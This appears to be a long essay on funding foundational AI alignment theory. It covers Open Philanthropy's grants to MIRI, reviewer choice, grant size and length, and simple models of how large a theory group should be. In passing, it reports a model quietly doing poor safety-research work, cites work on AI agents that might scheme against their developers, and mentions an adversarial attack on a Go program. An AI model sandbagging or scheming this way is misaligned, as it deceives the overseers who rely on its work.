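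Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each written paper, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth item, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano reviewed that result and attended a presentation on it, but no outside reviewer saw it. The advisers thought the reviewed work, taken together, was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

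MIRI had predicted that reviewers with so little time would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress. The prediction may have been right, though it would also be convenient for a group whose work was weak. MIRI later explained that some of the papers illustrated two simple approaches to logical uncertainty that were hard to reconcile, and that separating the two had been a key insight on the way to logical induction. Someone who read only the papers would have seen modest results and missed why they mattered. A commenter who knew mathematics doctoral students at Oxford thought some of the most talented of them could plausibly have produced the work, a much higher standard than Open Philanthropy's wording implied.

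Open Philanthropy's staff felt they could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They settled on $500,000 for one year, to signal that they valued MIRI without fully endorsing it. Several of their reasons had little to do with MIRI's papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem early, it thought differently from other groups, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

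Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI was not tied to a set topic. MIRI (2016) told supporters that the money would pay for work on both its agent foundations and machine learning agendas, and would help the research team double again. But Open Philanthropy also described what it would probably want to see in two years: a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the existing research, impressive results in machine learning, or some new kind of benefit. A group that took this list seriously would have moved towards work that outsiders could judge. However, MIRI had announced its machine learning agenda in May 2016, some months before the grant, so the award itself can't explain that change.

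### One enthusiastic reviewer

Open Philanthropy renewed its support sooner than it had expected, and on a much larger scale. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years and a new aim of covering about half of MIRI's budget. A main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom colleagues considered outstanding. On balance, the technical advisers were still sceptical, but Open Philanthropy was now more confident that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

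The change surprised at least one critic, who had thought the 2016 review damning and lost a $1,000 bet, at even odds, that the next one would not be more favourable.

How a funder combines reviewers' opinions can matter as much as the opinions themselves. Suppose three reviewers score one proposal 7, 7 and 7 out of ten, and another 10, 5 and 3. A funder who averages the scores will choose the first, by 7 to 6, while one who looks for a single strong supporter will choose the second. Foundational proposals probably get mixed scores more often than empirical ones, because reviewers disagree about whether the whole approach is relevant, so averaging puts them at a disadvantage. The 2017 decision was closer to the second method. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, deliberately favours applicants who excite at least one of its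 assessors. The drawback is that a bad proposal can get through if just one assessor is mistaken.

Logical induction also shows how a funder can undervalue research by reviewing it too early. It was the strongest item in the 2016 review, but it counted for little because it had not yet been written up. A year later, when other people could read it, the same theorem helped to raise MIRI's support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year.

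### From reviewers to a committee

Later awards came with less explanation. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) describes a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the 2017 grant. The amount came from the pooled judgements of a committee that advised on grants related to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The same committee set the sum the following year, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020). Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, contributed $6.24 million. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, provided the other $1.46 million.

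| Award | Amount | Period | Average per year | Main basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 | Technical review, tempered by other considerations |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years | $1.25 million | Earlier case for MIRI, plus one outside review |
| 2019 | $2.65 million | 2 years | $1.33 million | Committee's pooled judgements |
| 2020 | $7.70 million | 2 years | $3.85 million | Committee's pooled judgements |

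The 2020 grant and the remainder of the 2019 award together came to $4.38 million a year. MIRI (2020) expected this to cover about 60 per cent of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. In five years, its main source of funding had changed from individual donors to one grant-maker.

MIRI mostly didn't follow its grant-maker's preferences. Open Philanthropy had asked for research that was easier to evaluate, but in 2018 MIRI stopped publishing by default, which made its research harder to evaluate. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI grew anyway, seemingly in part because it trusted the judgement and values of the people there. Such trust gives researchers a lot of freedom, but a new group can't count on it, and an outsider with a better theory may never get it.

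The money probably had more effect on whom MIRI hired. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had complained that MIRI's staff, apart from Taylor, had almost no hands-on experience of machine learning. The 2017 grant was mostly for salaries, including those of research engineers. Theorists were so scarce that growing fast meant hiring programmers, so Open Philanthropy didn't have to ask for less theory. A funder who pays for rapid growth tends to get whatever work the available recruits can do.

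The two-year grant from 2020 ended while MIRI was giving up on its own alignment research. A critic of Open Philanthropy later listed MIRI and FHI among the organisations that could not get funding from it. The critic also attributed ARC's lack of support to a conflict of interest between Christiano and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a field this small, where the people best able to judge a theorist's work are often the theorist's friends or former colleagues. A rule against them may therefore deny a good group funding for reasons unrelated to its research.

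MIRI could manage without its largest funder because it had found others. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave it cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million. Open Philanthropy was spending more on research into current methods. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records $14,459,002 recommended in April 2022 alone, nearly as much as MIRI's four general grants combined ($14.6 million).

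### Who was qualified to judge?

In 2017 Dai questioned the choice of advisers who assessed MIRI. Dai observed that all four (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) either had a background in machine learning or now favoured an approach to alignment based on it. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), Amodei was a research scientist at Baidu's AI laboratory and Steinhardt was a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford when they were already advising Open Philanthropy.

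Dai contrasted this with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted anyone likely to be critical, such as an HRAD researcher, and Christiano and Amodei worked for OpenAI. Dai thought this looked bad for an organisation trying to avoid blind spots. Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, made a different complaint about the same grant. He argued that if OpenAI was not working on problems relevant to superintelligence, its existence would draw attention and money away from groups that were, such as MIRI.

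One participant, who was careful not to speak for Open Philanthropy, defended the grant while being "pretty critical of deep learning", but agreed that the public explanation of the OpenAI grant did not reflect well on Open Philanthropy. They could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning. Dai answered by naming eight people from an online forum for agent foundations, including Armstrong, Demski and Kosoy. Three of the eight had joined MIRI since the 2016 grant.

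Both sides had a point. Open Philanthropy noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. If understanding the work made people rate it more highly, a panel with less experience of it would have rated it too low. But Dai's candidates had chosen to work on these problems, which people rarely do unless they already think the problems are important, so a panel drawn from them would probably have rated the work too high. A mixed panel would have been better, though it might only have made the disagreement more visible.

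Dai also worried more generally about comparing agendas of different ages. Dewey thought Christiano's approach, in which an AI system learns to reason from human examples and feedback, looked more promising than HRAD. Dai suspected this was partly because fewer people had criticised it, and estimated that it had received less than a tenth as much online discussion. Christiano replied that his approach was concrete enough to write as code, which made it easier to criticise, and that many of its difficulties would eventually arise for MIRI too. Dewey, adding to comments by "Jacob and Paul" (apparently Steinhardt and Christiano), found the arguments for Christiano's approach more solid even though only one person was making them. Dai then pointed out that Christiano had become more pessimistic about parts of the approach during 2016.

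A funder can't easily correct for this, but can avoid relying entirely on the comparison. A comment under *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes an argument by Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, for treating the field as a portfolio. She argued that MIRI's work was useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring and that might turn out to be right. This argument justifies keeping some people on an unpopular agenda, but gives no reason to fund a second group that shares the same assumptions.

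### Long grants and large grants

A short grant can change a researcher's choice of problem even if nobody reads the application closely. Suppose a theory group makes a major discovery once every three years on average, at random times. It has a 72 per cent chance of having nothing major to show after one year, and a 19 per cent chance after five. Another group completes three small projects a year on average, so it has a 5 per cent chance of having nothing to show after one year. If both kinds of group must show results every year to have their grants renewed, most theory groups will fail the first time, even if their discoveries would have been worth the wait. Researchers can foresee this, and some will choose the small projects.

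Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied the effect of patient funding in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They compared 73 scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with 393 who had won early-career prizes and relied mainly on the US National Institutes of Health. The Howard Hughes institute chooses people instead of projects, funds them for five years at a time and is lenient at the first renewal. The National Institutes of Health fund specified projects, usually for a shorter time, and are less forgiving of failure. After adjusting for the scientists' earlier careers, the study found that the Howard Hughes scientists published 39 per cent more papers, and 96 per cent more papers among the most cited 1 per cent. They also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work.

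The patient funder also offered more money and prestige, so the study can't isolate the effect of the grant's length. No adjustment can fully account for the funder's skill in picking people, either. But the increase in both successes and failures is what one would expect if scientists had taken more risks. MIRI had similar freedom from 2017 to 2020 and used it to attempt its riskiest project. Its grants may therefore have been well designed even though the project failed.

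The evidence on grant size points towards smaller grants. In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Fortin and Currie compared the funding that Canadian university researchers in three disciplines received from the national science council with four measures of their impact over four years, including total citations and the number of highly cited papers. Researchers with larger grants had only slightly more impact, so they had less impact per dollar. Researchers whose funding increased did not reliably do better afterwards, and those with extra money from a second council were no more productive than the rest. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen reached a similar conclusion in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2020), after screening 3,567 articles and examining 92 closely. Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading money more widely, and many empirical studies found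 that returns levelled off or diminished as grants grew.

A funder can follow both findings by making long grants that are small per year. At $300,000 per person a year, $3 million would pay ten theorists for one year or two theorists for five. The second option seems better for work that takes years to show results, provided the funder can identify the right two.

These studies apply only partly to foundational AI safety. A Canadian professor who loses half a grant still has a university salary, whereas a theorist at a small nonprofit may lose their job. When a grant doesn't cover a full salary, the researcher often does other work instead. The benefit of spreading money across more people also depends on having enough good applicants, and foundational AI safety may not have them.

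### Who pays for theory now?

In 2025 Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving that November, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. The invitation listed 21 research areas, mostly experimental. The two mathematical areas were estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internal workings, which is the problem ARC works on, and the theory of which solutions neural networks tend to learn. Two more areas invited conceptual work and ambitious new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Theorists could therefore apply, but the list suited theorists of neural networks better than decision theorists.

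The British government funds a broader range of theory. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, offering grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The project invited work in computational complexity, game theory, learning theory and information theory, as well as experimental research. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million and made its first 60 awards. ARIA set aside £59 million for its programme on provably safe AI. Public money can reach university theorists who would not apply to an AI safety charity, but it may also narrow foundational work to questions that existing academic fields already know how to study.

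There is no good estimate of the share of safety money that goes to foundational research. Theorists made up 2 to 4 per cent of the people McAleese counted, and foundational research's share of the money is probably lower than that because theorists need little computing power.

AI companies have begun to pay for some of this work. Anthropic was among the Alignment Project's first partners, and OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million. Much more may come from individuals. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The effect on theory is still hard to see, but two of the co-founders, Amodei and Olah, were among the four advisers who found MIRI's papers unimpressive in 2016. If they still hold similar views, the new money will mostly go to people who work on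 real models.

### Quick results and real systems

Critics of the field's growth complain that money and recognition draw researchers towards problems with quick results. Academic rewards can have this effect on empirical groups too. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, tried to train a model that would avoid a certain kind of failure on any input, including inputs chosen by an adversary. A leading machine learning conference accepted the resulting paper, but according to an adviser to the project, the reviewers mostly liked the way the team had defined failure by human judgement, which the team cared about much less. A group that depended on such reviewers for its next grant would have had a reason to pursue that part of the project instead.

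The same project also shows the advantage of experiments. Redwood tried simpler versions, made less progress than it wanted and stopped after several months. The adviser thought a faster team could have stopped after one or two months. MIRI took about three years to abandon its main 2017 project. MIRI was attempting something harder, but it also had fewer ways to find out that it was on the wrong track.

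In the discussion of *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, one commenter objected that HRAD had no mechanism for empirical feedback, and promised to pay more attention once theorists proposed experiments that could disprove their theories. Dewey agreed that more feedback was possible and gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Searching every possible continuation would identify the best move, but that would take too long, so AlphaGo has to estimate it. This is a form of logical uncertainty, so a good theory of logical uncertainty might predict how such programs fail.

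Researchers eventually found a serious failure in superhuman Go programs through experiment rather than theory. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in more than 97 per cent of games, even though the opponent loses to human amateurs. Logical induction had been public for years but had not led anyone to predict this. This proves little, because it is one example and few theorists had tried to predict such failures.

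Theorists can also learn from feedback what they need to describe. Another commenter gave the example of programs in which several processes change the same data. Such processes may overwrite each other's work, or each may wait for another to finish, so none ever does. Computer scientists developed temporal logic to state exactly what they want to happen, for instance that every process requesting a resource will eventually get it. The logic covers only part of a program's design, but engineers find it useful because it deals with failures they had already seen.

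Soares's reply to Dewey suggests why feedback from experiments may come too late for AI. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The choice looked minor and worked well, but decades later it was still a major source of security flaws. By the time the feedback arrived, too much software depended on the choice to reverse it. A funder is right to ask for tests if dangerous mistakes mostly show up first in weaker systems. But if mistakes in the foundations of AI are like the one in C, early experiments will look reassuring and a funder who relies on them will support the wrong work.

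Funders can ask theorists for something that others can check without resolving this disagreement. ARC adopted such a test when it set out to match sampling, and the test didn't yet require ARC's methods to be useful for real models. Decision theory has no comparable benchmark. A funder who insisted on one now would probably get less decision theory and more work on problems that already have one.

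## How large should a group be if its research agenda will probably not be needed?

A theory can be worth studying even if nobody is likely to need it, but that does not settle how many people should study it. In 2017, Dewey, then at Open Philanthropy, put the chance that HRAD would be a significant help at about 10 per cent, and thought MIRI was already about the right size to pursue it. One reader replied that a 10 per cent chance would justify employing everyone available. They disagreed mostly because they assumed different things about how much each extra researcher would add, and about whether the aim was to finish the theory or to find out whether it mattered.

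### How Dewey reached 10 per cent

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey began with the best case he could make for MIRI's position. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may eventually lose the ability to intervene. Designers without a satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic, so they should develop that account first. Dewey agreed with much of this, including that the existing formal theories were unsatisfying. His main doubt was whether work on highly reliable agent design would produce an account that fitted the systems people actually build.

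Dewey put the chance that it would at roughly 25 per cent. To run an ideal theory on a real machine, engineers would have to approximate it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. The theory's concepts might also be the wrong ones for a real system. For example, describing a neural network as an approximation to an ideal predictor may reveal nothing about how it might fail. Dewey was also discouraged that few AI researchers he respected were enthusiastic about HRAD. Together, these doubts lowered his credence to about 20 per cent.

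That figure assumes that HRAD becomes highly mature and that people do relatively little other alignment research. The second assumption was unrealistic. Dewey was about 75 per cent confident that other research was more promising, especially approaches like Christiano's, in which AI systems learn from people how to reason. If such an approach works, HRAD has little left to add, so he lowered his credence to about 10 per cent and used that figure for decisions. Multiplying 20 by 25 per cent would give 5 per cent, but that would treat his confidence that other research was more promising as confidence that it would make HRAD unnecessary, which is a stronger claim.

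Dewey also set a lower limit. MIRI's researchers had thought about the problem for years and were far more optimistic than he was, and he thought it would be a mistake to put the chance that they were closer to the truth at only 1 per cent. He expected some parts of his assessment to be wrong but did not know which.

The 10 and 20 per cent figures do not account for the chance that anyone completes the theory in time. If the 10 per cent figure is right and researchers have a one in five chance of finishing in time, HRAD should help in only 2 per cent of cases.

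Some developments since 2017 should lower the estimate. Much of Dewey's credence came from the possibility that advanced AI would be unlike the machine learning of the time, but today's leading systems are still neural networks trained on data. His preferred alternative has had mixed results. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), an essay by a researcher who has followed the field since 2009, points out that language models have been better than people at answering questions about human values since about GPT-4. But a system can answer such questions well without being motivated by those values. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had quietly done poor work on some safety research, which suggests that training on human feedback has not solved this problem.

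### Seven people, or everyone

Dewey weighed three other factors before deciding how much HRAD work to support. He expected Open Philanthropy's technical grants to do most of their good by increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its dangers, and HRAD was poor at this because it had attracted few AI researchers. But other funders were likely to neglect HRAD, so Open Philanthropy's money would make more difference if the work turned out to be useful. MIRI could also expand with money alone, whereas other safety grants had usually taken a lot of staff time to arrange.

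Dewey wanted enough HRAD work to keep producing evidence about whether it applied to advanced AI, to let outside researchers discover it and perhaps become advocates, and to make it reasonably likely that people would find out if it mattered more than it seemed to. He thought MIRI, which then had seven to 11 researchers, was about the right size for this. As far as he knew, MIRI's own staff did not think it was too small to keep making steady progress. He was ambivalent about funding MIRI to do more.

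A commenter who signed as "Eli" suspected that Dewey would have said the same if MIRI had been half or double the size. He suggested ignoring MIRI's size and asking how many people should work on a topic with a 10 per cent chance of being instrumental in saving humanity. Eli put the chance higher, but thought that even at 10 per cent the answer was "as many as are available".

Eli's suspicion seems fair, because all of Dewey's reasons concern the minimum size of a group. They show that a group much smaller than MIRI might fail to produce evidence or attract advocates, but not what a group twice MIRI's size would add. The remark about steady progress doesn't show this either, because five people can be enough to keep improving a theory indefinitely but far too few to finish it before advanced AI arrives.

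However, Eli's answer leaves out what the researchers would otherwise do. A good theorist could often do other safety work, which Dewey thought was more promising.

### What one more researcher has to add

A simple model shows how far these assumptions can push the answer. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a group of N people has a chance of c × ln N of finishing its theory in time, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of the group adds the same amount. Let p be the credence that a finished theory would be needed, and let v be how much each researcher would add to the chance of a good outcome by working elsewhere. The net benefit of the group is

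p × c × ln N − v × N

One more person adds about pc/N to the first term and v to the second. The group should grow until these are equal, which happens at

N = pc/v

Suppose c is 0.1, so each doubling of the group adds about 7 percentage points to its chance of finishing, and v is 0.001, so each person would add 0.1 percentage points by working elsewhere. The best size is then 10 people if p, the chance that the agenda will be needed, is 10 per cent, and 20 people if p is 20 per cent. When p is 10 per cent, a group of ten has a 23 per cent chance of finishing and so a 2.3 per cent chance of finishing something that people need. The same ten people would have added 1 percentage point elsewhere, so the net gain is 1.3 percentage points.

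The result depends just as much on v, which nobody has measured. If 750 safety researchers each added 0.001, together they would add 75 percentage points, so the average contribution can hardly be higher than 0.001, and the next researcher would probably add less. If v is 0.0004 and p is still 10 per cent, the best size is 25, slightly more than the two dozen full-time theorists in McAleese's broader count. On that assumption Eli is right, and a funder should hire every theorist available.

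How the chance of finishing rises with N matters even more. In the table, v is always 0.001. The square-root column assumes that the chance rises with the square root of N, with the rate set so that ten people is also the best size at 10 per cent. The linear column assumes that each researcher adds the same 0.75 percentage points to the chance.

| Credence that the theory will be needed | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns | Linear returns |
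|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 people | 2 or 3 people | No one |
| 10% | 10 people | 10 people | No one |
| 20% | 20 people | 40 people | Everyone |
| 40% | 40 people | 160 people | Everyone |

With linear returns, the best group size changes from no one to everyone when the credence that the theory will matter reaches about 13 per cent. Dewey's two figures fall on either side of that threshold, and he would not have claimed to know his credence so precisely. With logarithmic returns, the same uncertainty only doubles or halves the group. A funder who believes in diminishing returns can therefore use a rougher estimate of whether the theory will matter.

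### Why returns might be logarithmic

Some research problems are so unfamiliar that nobody can estimate their difficulty to the nearest factor of ten. In his 2014 Oxford lecture *Prioritising under uncertainty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed simple models for choosing between such problems, and he developed them in essays for the Future of Humanity Institute. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture about prime numbers, and describing human values concretely.

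He assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty D. Researchers solve it completely once they have spent D in total, and not at all before then. Someone who has very little idea of D should spread their belief roughly evenly over orders of magnitude, so that D is as likely to be between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If x is the smallest plausible difficulty and y the largest, the chance of success by the time researchers have spent z is

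ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose a theory could plausibly take anywhere from 50 to 500,000 person-years. Then ln(y/x) is about 9.2, and each doubling of effort adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. N people who work for T years provide NT person-years, so for a fixed T the chance rises with ln N, as in the model above, with c equal to 1/9.2, or about 0.11. A c of exactly 0.1 would mean that the hardest case is about 22,000 times as difficult as the easiest.

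The chance that an extra person-year will complete the theory falls quickly, from about 0.2 per cent for the first one after the minimum of 50 to about 0.03 per cent after 500 person-years without success.

Cotton-Barratt thinks whole research fields also tend to have logarithmic returns. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries grew at a steady rate while the resources spent on science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States followed a similar pattern. Cotton-Barratt explains this by supposing that a field's many problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones. Researchers solve the easy ones first, so each further batch of equal value takes several times as much work as the last.

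If one discovery matters far more than all the rest, as many theorists think is the case in alignment, the explanation fails and the single-problem version is more suitable. Returns may also be better than logarithmic when a field is new. In a study that Cotton-Barratt describes, Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of all contributors in young fields and with the logarithm in mature ones. Foundational AI safety is young, so the square-root column may be more accurate, although the number of first-rate contributors is only a rough measure of progress.

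Returns can also be worse than logarithmic. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers cases in which some lines of inquiry are far more promising than others and researchers can tell fairly reliably which are best. In those cases, the first few lines provide most of the possible benefit, and a small group could pursue them without much help.

People who know something about a problem's structure should use that knowledge instead of assuming ignorance. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had yet worked on a vaccine for it, but raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would plainly not have been enough to vaccinate billions of people. A foundational theory may likewise need a large and fairly predictable amount of engineering before it affects a real AI system. If that engineering takes 1,000 person-years, expanding a theory group from five people to ten would contribute little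 of it, and the group's success depends on whether a company is willing to do the rest.

The same reasoning makes it harder to dismiss foundational work as hopelessly difficult. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that anyone who considers one problem 100 times less tractable than another is making an unusually strong claim. They must think that the easier problem is exceptionally tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the harder one. Critics of HRAD could reasonably claim that nobody has a feasible plan for it, but they would need to argue for that separately.

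### A team that only has to find out

Dewey mainly wanted to learn whether HRAD mattered, and the best group size for finding out may be small and nearly fixed. Suppose a five-person study has a 20 per cent chance of raising a funder's credence to 50 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of lowering it to zero, so that the average is still 10 per cent. With c at 0.1 and v at 0.001 again, the funder would then employ 50 people if the credence rose and none if it fell. The expected gain, after subtracting the cost of the study, is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for employing ten people straight away.

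That comparison assumes that the study takes no time away from the main work, that 50 suitable people exist and that the study gives a clear answer. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020), Issa Rice tried to work out what the two sides would need to settle. For HRAD to be the top priority, approaches based on machine learning have to be unpromising, and at least one of the following has to be true:

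- Even an imprecise theory of rationality would help people align AI.
- Researchers can find a precise theory for building a rational agent from the ground up, and people can use it to align AI.
- Researchers can find a precise theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent, including one that somebody else built by other methods.

A theory group can investigate these three possibilities. But it can't learn much about the prospects of machine learning approaches by doing more theory, and has to get that evidence from people elsewhere. One reader also thought Rice had set the standard too high, and that HRAD might be worth prioritising if it belonged to the smallest set of results alignment needs beyond what mainstream researchers would produce on their own.

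Dewey thought that if a lack of fundamental understanding was dangerous, some informative failures would probably occur in weaker AI systems first. Researchers could then see that they needed something like HRAD. This is a good argument for keeping at least a few specialists, because they could recognise such a failure and train others. But expanding a group takes time, and Dewey expected some failures to appear only in very capable systems.

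Years without success are also difficult to interpret. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Nicholas Wu (2026) analyses someone who can keep trying an existing approach or spend resources to think of a new one. Each approach is either sound or flawed, and the problem is either easy or hard. A flawed approach never works, and a sound one works sooner if the problem is easy. Failure may therefore mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard.

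Suppose an approach has an even chance of being sound and the problem has an even chance of being easy. A sound approach takes an average of five years to succeed if the problem is easy and 50 if it is hard. After ten years without success, the chance that the approach is sound has fallen from 50 to 32 per cent. If the team had known that the problem was easy, the chance would have fallen to 12 per cent. A team that worked twice as fast would get the same evidence in five years, so extra people can bring the verdict forward but don't make it less ambiguous. Soares faced this ambiguity when MIRI's main project failed in 2020.

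Nicholas Wu shows that the best strategy in this situation is to alternate between new approaches and abandoned ones. As failures accumulate, the whole problem looks harder, so the early failure of an older idea counts less against it. If the difficulty is already known, there is never a reason to return to an abandoned approach. A funder who closes a theory group after a few bad years therefore loses the group's ability to revisit old approaches as well as its current project, unless its members stay in touch or leave good records. MIRI's former agent foundations researchers did regroup at Resolution, but it took them about two years.

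### Enough people to finish

Being able to continue is a much lower standard than being able to finish by a given date. The next table again uses difficulties from 50 to 500,000 person-years and assumes that the work divides perfectly among the staff.

| Group size | Chance of finishing in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 15% | 23% |
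| 40 | 15% | 23% | 30% |
| 100 | 25% | 33% | 40% |

The group of five could make real progress every year for ten years and still have no chance of finishing, because even the easiest plausible version of the theory takes 50 person-years.

A shorter deadline has two opposite effects on the best group size. If each researcher would add 0.01 percentage points a year elsewhere, the model gives a best total amount of work rather than a best headcount. At a credence of 20 per cent, that total is about 217 person-years, equivalent to 11 people for 20 years or 43 people for five. Less time therefore calls for more people at once, but extra people can only partly make up for lost time because some work has to be done in sequence.

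At a credence of 10 per cent, the best total falls to about 109 person-years. That much work would add 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, but the same people would add 1.1 points elsewhere, so the funder should support nobody unless the purpose is to learn. The formula N = pc/v gives the best size for a group but not whether the group is better than none. In this example, only the higher of Dewey's two figures justifies an attempt to finish the agenda.

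MIRI's leaders made a judgement of this kind when they parted with the agent foundations team in 2024.

### The people who are available

Funding "as many as are available", as Eli suggested, would have committed a funder to fewer people than it seems, because suitable people were scarce. MIRI once said it was mainly short of people who could generate promising new ideas and executives who could run large alignment projects mostly by themselves. Hiring more people may add very little if the next candidate is much less productive than the existing staff.

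Suppose a group has five excellent theorists and can hire others who would each make a fifth as much progress. At a credence of 10 per cent, with c at 0.1, the first such recruit adds 0.04 percentage points. If that person would add the usual 0.1 points elsewhere, the group should not hire them, and its best headcount is five. If recruits would be only a fifth as useful elsewhere too, each would add 0.02 points there, and the group should hire 25 of them, for a headcount of 30. This ignores the time it takes to supervise them.

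The people best suited to a foundational group are therefore those with the greatest advantage in theory over other work. A logician with no interest in training neural networks may be a good hire even if the theory is unlikely to matter, while someone equally good at theory who could also lead an important empirical project may not be. A funder who judges every candidate using the same credence in the theory and the same ideal group size will miss this difference.

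AI labour may ease the shortage of some kinds of researcher more than others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a programme in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research and estimate whether the next generation of agents is likely to scheme, meaning to work secretly against its developers. A trustworthy estimate requires several tasks that people find hard to check. If judging whether a theory applies to a real system is similarly hard to check, the scarcest kind of researcher would remain about as scarce even if AI made proofs easy to produce.

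### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

Christopher Olah, one of the advisers in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, drew a well-known scale of how hard alignment might be, running from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to put numbers on the scale, using language models' estimates of the person-years each effort took.

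| Effort | Period | Estimated person-years | Mainly theoretical or scientific part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | About 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | 500–1,200, thermodynamics |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | 250–350, early theorists and pioneers |
| P versus NP | First 55 years | 3,000–6,000 | Nearly all |
| AI safety | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 | 100–1,200, theory of how networks learn |

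These numbers are very rough. Boiler inspectors make up most of the steam engine total, and the low estimates for its parts add up to 12,600 rather than 15,000. For AI safety, the author combined the lowest and highest results of several attempts. ChatGPT's estimates tended to be much higher than Claude's, and he found no clear reason for this. McAleese's figures provide a partial check. If the 604 technical jobs he counted in 2025 were the result of steady growth at 21 to 26 per cent a year, the total up to and including 2025 would be about 3,000 to 3,500 person-years. That is just below the essay's range, but the essay also includes part-time and academic work that McAleese left out.

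The author thinks alignment is probably harder than steam engine safety and easier than Apollo, and that the field has done perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the work. On his figures, the total work required could be between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years. With 800 people and no growth, the rest would take between 18 and about 300 years. He assumes that 5 to 20 years remain, and recommends that the field more than double its growth rate and try to gain more time.

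The estimates for theoretical work are the most relevant to small organisations. On average, 8 to 20 people at a time worked on thermodynamics between 1820 and 1880, and 6 to 8 worked on early rocketry between 1903 and 1945. Both groups were about the size of a small theory group today, although the researchers were in different countries and often worked independently. Thermodynamics made up about 4 per cent of the estimated effort on steam engine safety, close to the share of theorists in McAleese's broader count of AI safety staff.

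But they also took a long time. If the foundations of alignment needed as much work as thermodynamics, today's two dozen theorists would take between 21 and 50 years to do it. Finishing in ten years would take 50 to 120 theorists, assuming they could work in parallel. Nobody knows whether the two subjects are similar in size, and the comparison doesn't show which deadline applies, but it illustrates how a small field could be large enough for one deadline and much too small for another.

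Dickens (2026) argues in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that even this level of difficulty would probably end in disaster unless governments and AI developers take extinction risk more seriously. Engineers had decades to learn from failed steam engines. Dickens notes that Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 and eventually gave up trying to improve it, and that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot did not build the first steam-powered vehicle until 1769 and forgot to include brakes. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, is more hopeful and expects developers to succeed if alignment only requires them to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect.

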